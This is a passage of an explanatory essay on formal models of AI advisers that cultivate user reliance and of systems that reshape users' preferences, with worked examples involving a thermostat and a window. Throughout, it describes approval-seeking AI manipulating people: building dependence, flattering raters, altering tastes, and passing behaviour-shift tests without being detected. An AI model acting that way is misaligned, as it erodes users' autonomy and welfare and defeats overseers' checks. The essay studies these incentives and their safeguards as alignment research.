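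Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that if stable preferences alone determined clicks, rearranging the page would have no effect. Because rearranging it does change clicks, someone who used clicks to measure what people want would partly be measuring how the platform arranged the page.

### An adviser people come to rely on

The argument that a listener can always ignore a message also lies behind "boxing", the idea of making an AI system safe by only letting it answer questions. Oberman objects that being free to ignore advice in a single exchange doesn't ensure safety over a whole relationship. He gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone, even though the driver's goals haven't changed.

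His model, from August 2026, has two equations. The first describes what happens in the world:

x_{t+1} ~ (1 − ε_t) · T₀(· | x_t) + ε_t · D(· | x_t, m_t)

With probability 1 − ε_t, the person does what they would have done anyway, and the next state follows the distribution T₀. With probability ε_t, they do as the message m_t directs, and the next state follows D. The second equation describes how that share changes:

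ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ) · ε_t + η(m_t) · (1 − ε_t)

Reliance fades at rate δ and grows at rate η, which depends on the message. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. The factor 1 − ε_t slows the growth as less independent behaviour remains.

Suppose the valve in the room stays at 22. B likes 18 best and would open the window every day if left alone. Opening it brings the room to 20 degrees, which B values at 0.5. Each day A advises B to keep the window shut, which B values at 0. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first few days go as follows.

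| Day | Share of behaviour that follows the advice | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.257 | 0.37 |

If A keeps building reliance, the share approaches η/(η + δ), or two thirds, and B's expected utility approaches 0.17. If A stops after day 4, the share shrinks each day by 5% of its current value.

A message can affect how much a person relies on an adviser, separately from the action it recommends. If an adviser builds reliance by recommending only what the person was going to do anyway, checking whether each message changes the person's behaviour won't detect this influence.

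### When building reliance pays

Oberman then asks when an adviser that seeks approval would choose to build reliance. In each round it can "answer", which is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance, or "cultivate", which builds reliance but is slightly less useful and lowers that round's approval by c. People who already rely on the adviser question it less, so it also receives an approval bonus of αε in every round.

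One cultivating message, sent when reliance is zero, raises ε by η. The adviser collects the resulting bonus from the next round onwards, and its discounted total is

αη · (γ + γ²(1 − δ) + γ³(1 − δ)² + ⋯) = αηγ / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

This exceeds the cost c when the adviser's discount factor γ is above

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

A more patient adviser has more reason to cultivate. With α = 1, c = η = 0.1 and no decay, the threshold for γ is 0.5. At γ = 0.45 the adviser always answers. At γ = 0.55 it loses 0.1 with each cultivating message, but gains 0.122 from the first and 0.110 from the second. It would gain only 0.099 from a third, because less independent behaviour is left to convert. The adviser therefore cultivates twice, reaches a share of 0.19 and answers from then on. At γ = 0.9 it keeps cultivating until the share reaches about 0.89.

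Limiting the length of the relationship has a similar effect to making the adviser less patient. Suppose η is 0.01, γ is 0.95, and a reset sets reliance back to zero at the end of every session. A cultivating message in the first round still lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises it by 0.01 in each later round. The discounted total of those later gains is 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 in a session of 16, so the message is worth sending only in the longer session.

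The incentive to cultivate appears abruptly, but the harm just past that point is tiny. Over 16 rounds it is worth cultivating only once, which raises the share of behaviour that follows the advice to 1%. With the same numbers and no resets, the adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds and raise that share to about 47%. The length of the relationship matters much more than exactly where the incentive appears.

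### What the safeguards limit

Oberman proves that the most obvious safeguard, checking at launch that people don't yet rely on the adviser, can't guarantee any limit on the eventual loss without knowing how patient the adviser is. Testers could also check that no message can shift behaviour by more than ε, the share of behaviour that currently follows messages. He shows that every message passes this test automatically, because the rest of behaviour doesn't follow messages at all. The share can therefore grow without any message failing the test.

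Capping ε at some level ε̄ throughout the relationship works better. The person's guaranteed value is what they can secure whatever the adviser says, and under the cap it can fall at most ε̄/(1 − γ)² below what they could achieve alone. For a cap of 5% and γ = 0.9, this is 5 out of a possible total of 10, so the limit is loose unless the cap is very low. The adviser may still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

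A cap also can't undo what has already happened. Suppose B could permanently sign away the right to open the window, and every day A advises B to do so. With a cap of 5%, the chance that B still has the right after 60 days is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

Resets remove the incentive to cultivate if sessions are short enough, but they don't limit an adviser's influence within a session. Someone who arrives already trusting the adviser may follow much of its advice from the first round. Resets have the same weakness as caps when advice leads to permanent changes. Caps also limit good advice along with bad, and resets erase what the adviser has learned about the person.

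All of this assumes that people who don't follow the advice act as if they had never read it. Oberman points out that a real driver might hear a recommended turn, infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Someone who can use messages in this way can guarantee at least as much as the person in the model, so the model may overstate the loss. It understates the loss in another respect, because it assumes that people keep their unaided skills, and a driver who has forgotten the way home regains nothing from a reset.

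The incentive to cultivate reliance depends on the approval bonus, which is an assumption of the model. If reliance brought no extra approval, even a very patient agent would not benefit from cultivating it. In the worked example, even the most helpful answer directs the person to an option they value at zero, so any reliance is harmful by construction. The numbers illustrate how the model works and aren't estimates from real users.

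Oberman cites *Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 analysis of real conversations by Sharma and colleagues, as evidence that people defer to AI assistants. Deference in a conversation fits the first equation. Testing the second equation would require following the same people over time and comparing them with similar people who had no assistant, since improvements in the assistant could also make people defer more.

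### When people's wants change

Oberman's model keeps the person's utility function fixed and leaves changes in it to future work. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take up that case. They add to the usual state s a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function becomes

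T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

One action by the AI system can change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. Each standard θ has its own reward function R_θ, and two of these functions may assign different rewards to the same event.

Suppose the valve can be set only to 20 or 22 and the window no longer opens. B likes 18 best, but after two days at 22, B gets used to the warmth and comes to like 22 best. The table shows B's total utility over ten days.

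| Preferences used to judge each day | Keep the room at 20 | Heat it to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| B's initial ones | 5 | 0 |
| B's current ones on that day | 5 | 8 |
| B's final ones | 5 | 10 |

The heating is bad according to B's initial preferences. If each day is judged by B's current preferences, the first two days are bad and the next eight are perfect. B's final preferences make all ten days perfect, even though B was miserable for the first two. So whether the heating counts as a rejected change depends on which of B's preferences the definition uses.

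Changing B's taste helps A here because B's original taste was hard to satisfy. If the valve could also provide 18 degrees, A could score 10 by all three standards without changing what B wants.

How far ahead the system plans also matters. Over three days, heating scores 1 by B's current preferences and keeping the room at 20 scores 1.5. Over five days, heating scores higher, at 3 compared with 2.5. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a person's average reward after a permanent change in preferences is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximises current rewards will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead.

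Under one definition, a policy influences a person's preferences if they develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for such influence if every optimal policy has this effect. This kind of incentive is broader than an instrumental control incentive, which requires the change in preferences to be a means to the system's goal.

Shorter planning is the remedy for Oberman's adviser, but it can create other incentives. Clickbait gets a click today but makes readers distrust later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, because only longer planning can account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A reset that stops an adviser from cultivating reliance could therefore make it more likely to exploit the trust people already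 have.

### No neutral standard

One argument for relying on initial preferences is that they existed before the AI system could affect them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He would value the first exposure at −100, but would then become a conspiracy theorist and value each further exposure at +100. Most people would favour Bob's original preferences over his later ones.

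However, the same mathematics can describe different situations. The figures for the heated room would also fit a child who dislikes the first two piano lessons and loves the next eight, and few people would say that the teacher should have stopped after the first. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify the right standard. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when he started using the system, a system that served his initial preferences would keep him one, and would pull him back if he started to change his mind.

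Judging an AI assistant's actions by a person's initial preferences doesn't prevent it from influencing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. If his AI assistant motivates him to become one, he will come to hate the life and rate each period of it −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still motivate him to become a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he is.

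They compare eight standards. One judges each moment by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the AI system. This allows for natural growth but rules out any improvement on it, and the system would still push Derek into poetry. Another maximises current satisfaction while forbidding any effect on how preferences develop, which leaves inaction as the only option in most of their examples. A third considers only one step at a time, which leads to the clickbait problem. A fourth treats a single set of preferences as correct, so somebody has to choose that set.

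Their own proposal allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better under some of those preferences without becoming worse under others. A tutor or therapist could still change a person, provided every version of that person would welcome the help. In the room, heating to 22 fails because the tenant who likes 18 gets 0 instead of 5, so A keeps the valve at 20. The same thing happens with Bob. Any disagreement between a person's possible selves can block an action, and the more the system could change people, the more possible selves could disagree.

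The eight standards are also limited because they assume that the designer knows every set of preferences a person could have and how an action would change them, and because they account only indirectly for a person's views about being influenced. For example, someone may enjoy the warm room but resent how they came to enjoy it, and a reward function that rates only events cannot directly represent that resentment.

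*Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a post about AI systems that learn what people want, calls a learning process uninfluenceable if, roughly, its result depends only on some fact that the agent can't control. In its example, an agent can wait for a human to confirm which of two goals is right, or it can pick one at random. Both goals are equally likely either way, but an agent that picks at random has made up an answer instead of learning one. If A tossed a coin to decide which temperature B liked, it would be doing the same.

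Learning what someone prefers requires that the preference already exist. In the comments on the post, one reader argues that people's wishes about the distant future don't yet exist in enough detail and will form only at the end of a long process of reflection. Another replies that those values must already be implicit in how a person's brain works, since otherwise the person would have no reason to care how the reflection turned out. If the first reader is right, anyone who helps with the reflection partly creates the wishes that come out of it. Similarly, a tenant who has never lived in a warm room may not yet have a preference about temperature, and anyone who helps them decide could partly create it.

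### Approval as evidence

Existing training methods rely heavily on approval. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise clicks over time to the standard of current preferences, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken the usual way of training language models on human feedback to the standard of final preferences, because people rate a response after reading it. Without special precautions, such training can reward a model for winning the rater over by flattery, sounding authoritative or hiding information. These comparisons are approximate, and Carroll and colleagues say they depend on simplifying assumptions.

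The political theorist Steven Lukes had already described a form of power that shapes what people want. Oberman, who discusses it in connection with his own model, notes that people subject to this power characteristically report no grievance. If A has heated the room to 22 degrees all winter and B doesn't complain, B may have liked that temperature all along, or may have grown used to it, been talked into it by an adviser, or given up on opening the window because it no longer has any effect.

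A record of what B chose before A arrived would show whether B's taste had changed, and giving B a working window would show whether B had merely given up. With many similar rooms, researchers could randomly assign some to have an adviser and compare what the tenants wanted afterwards, much as the search experiment compared arrangements of results. Even if all this showed that B now sincerely prefers 22 degrees, and only because of A, someone would still have to decide whether A should have respected B's earlier preference for 18.
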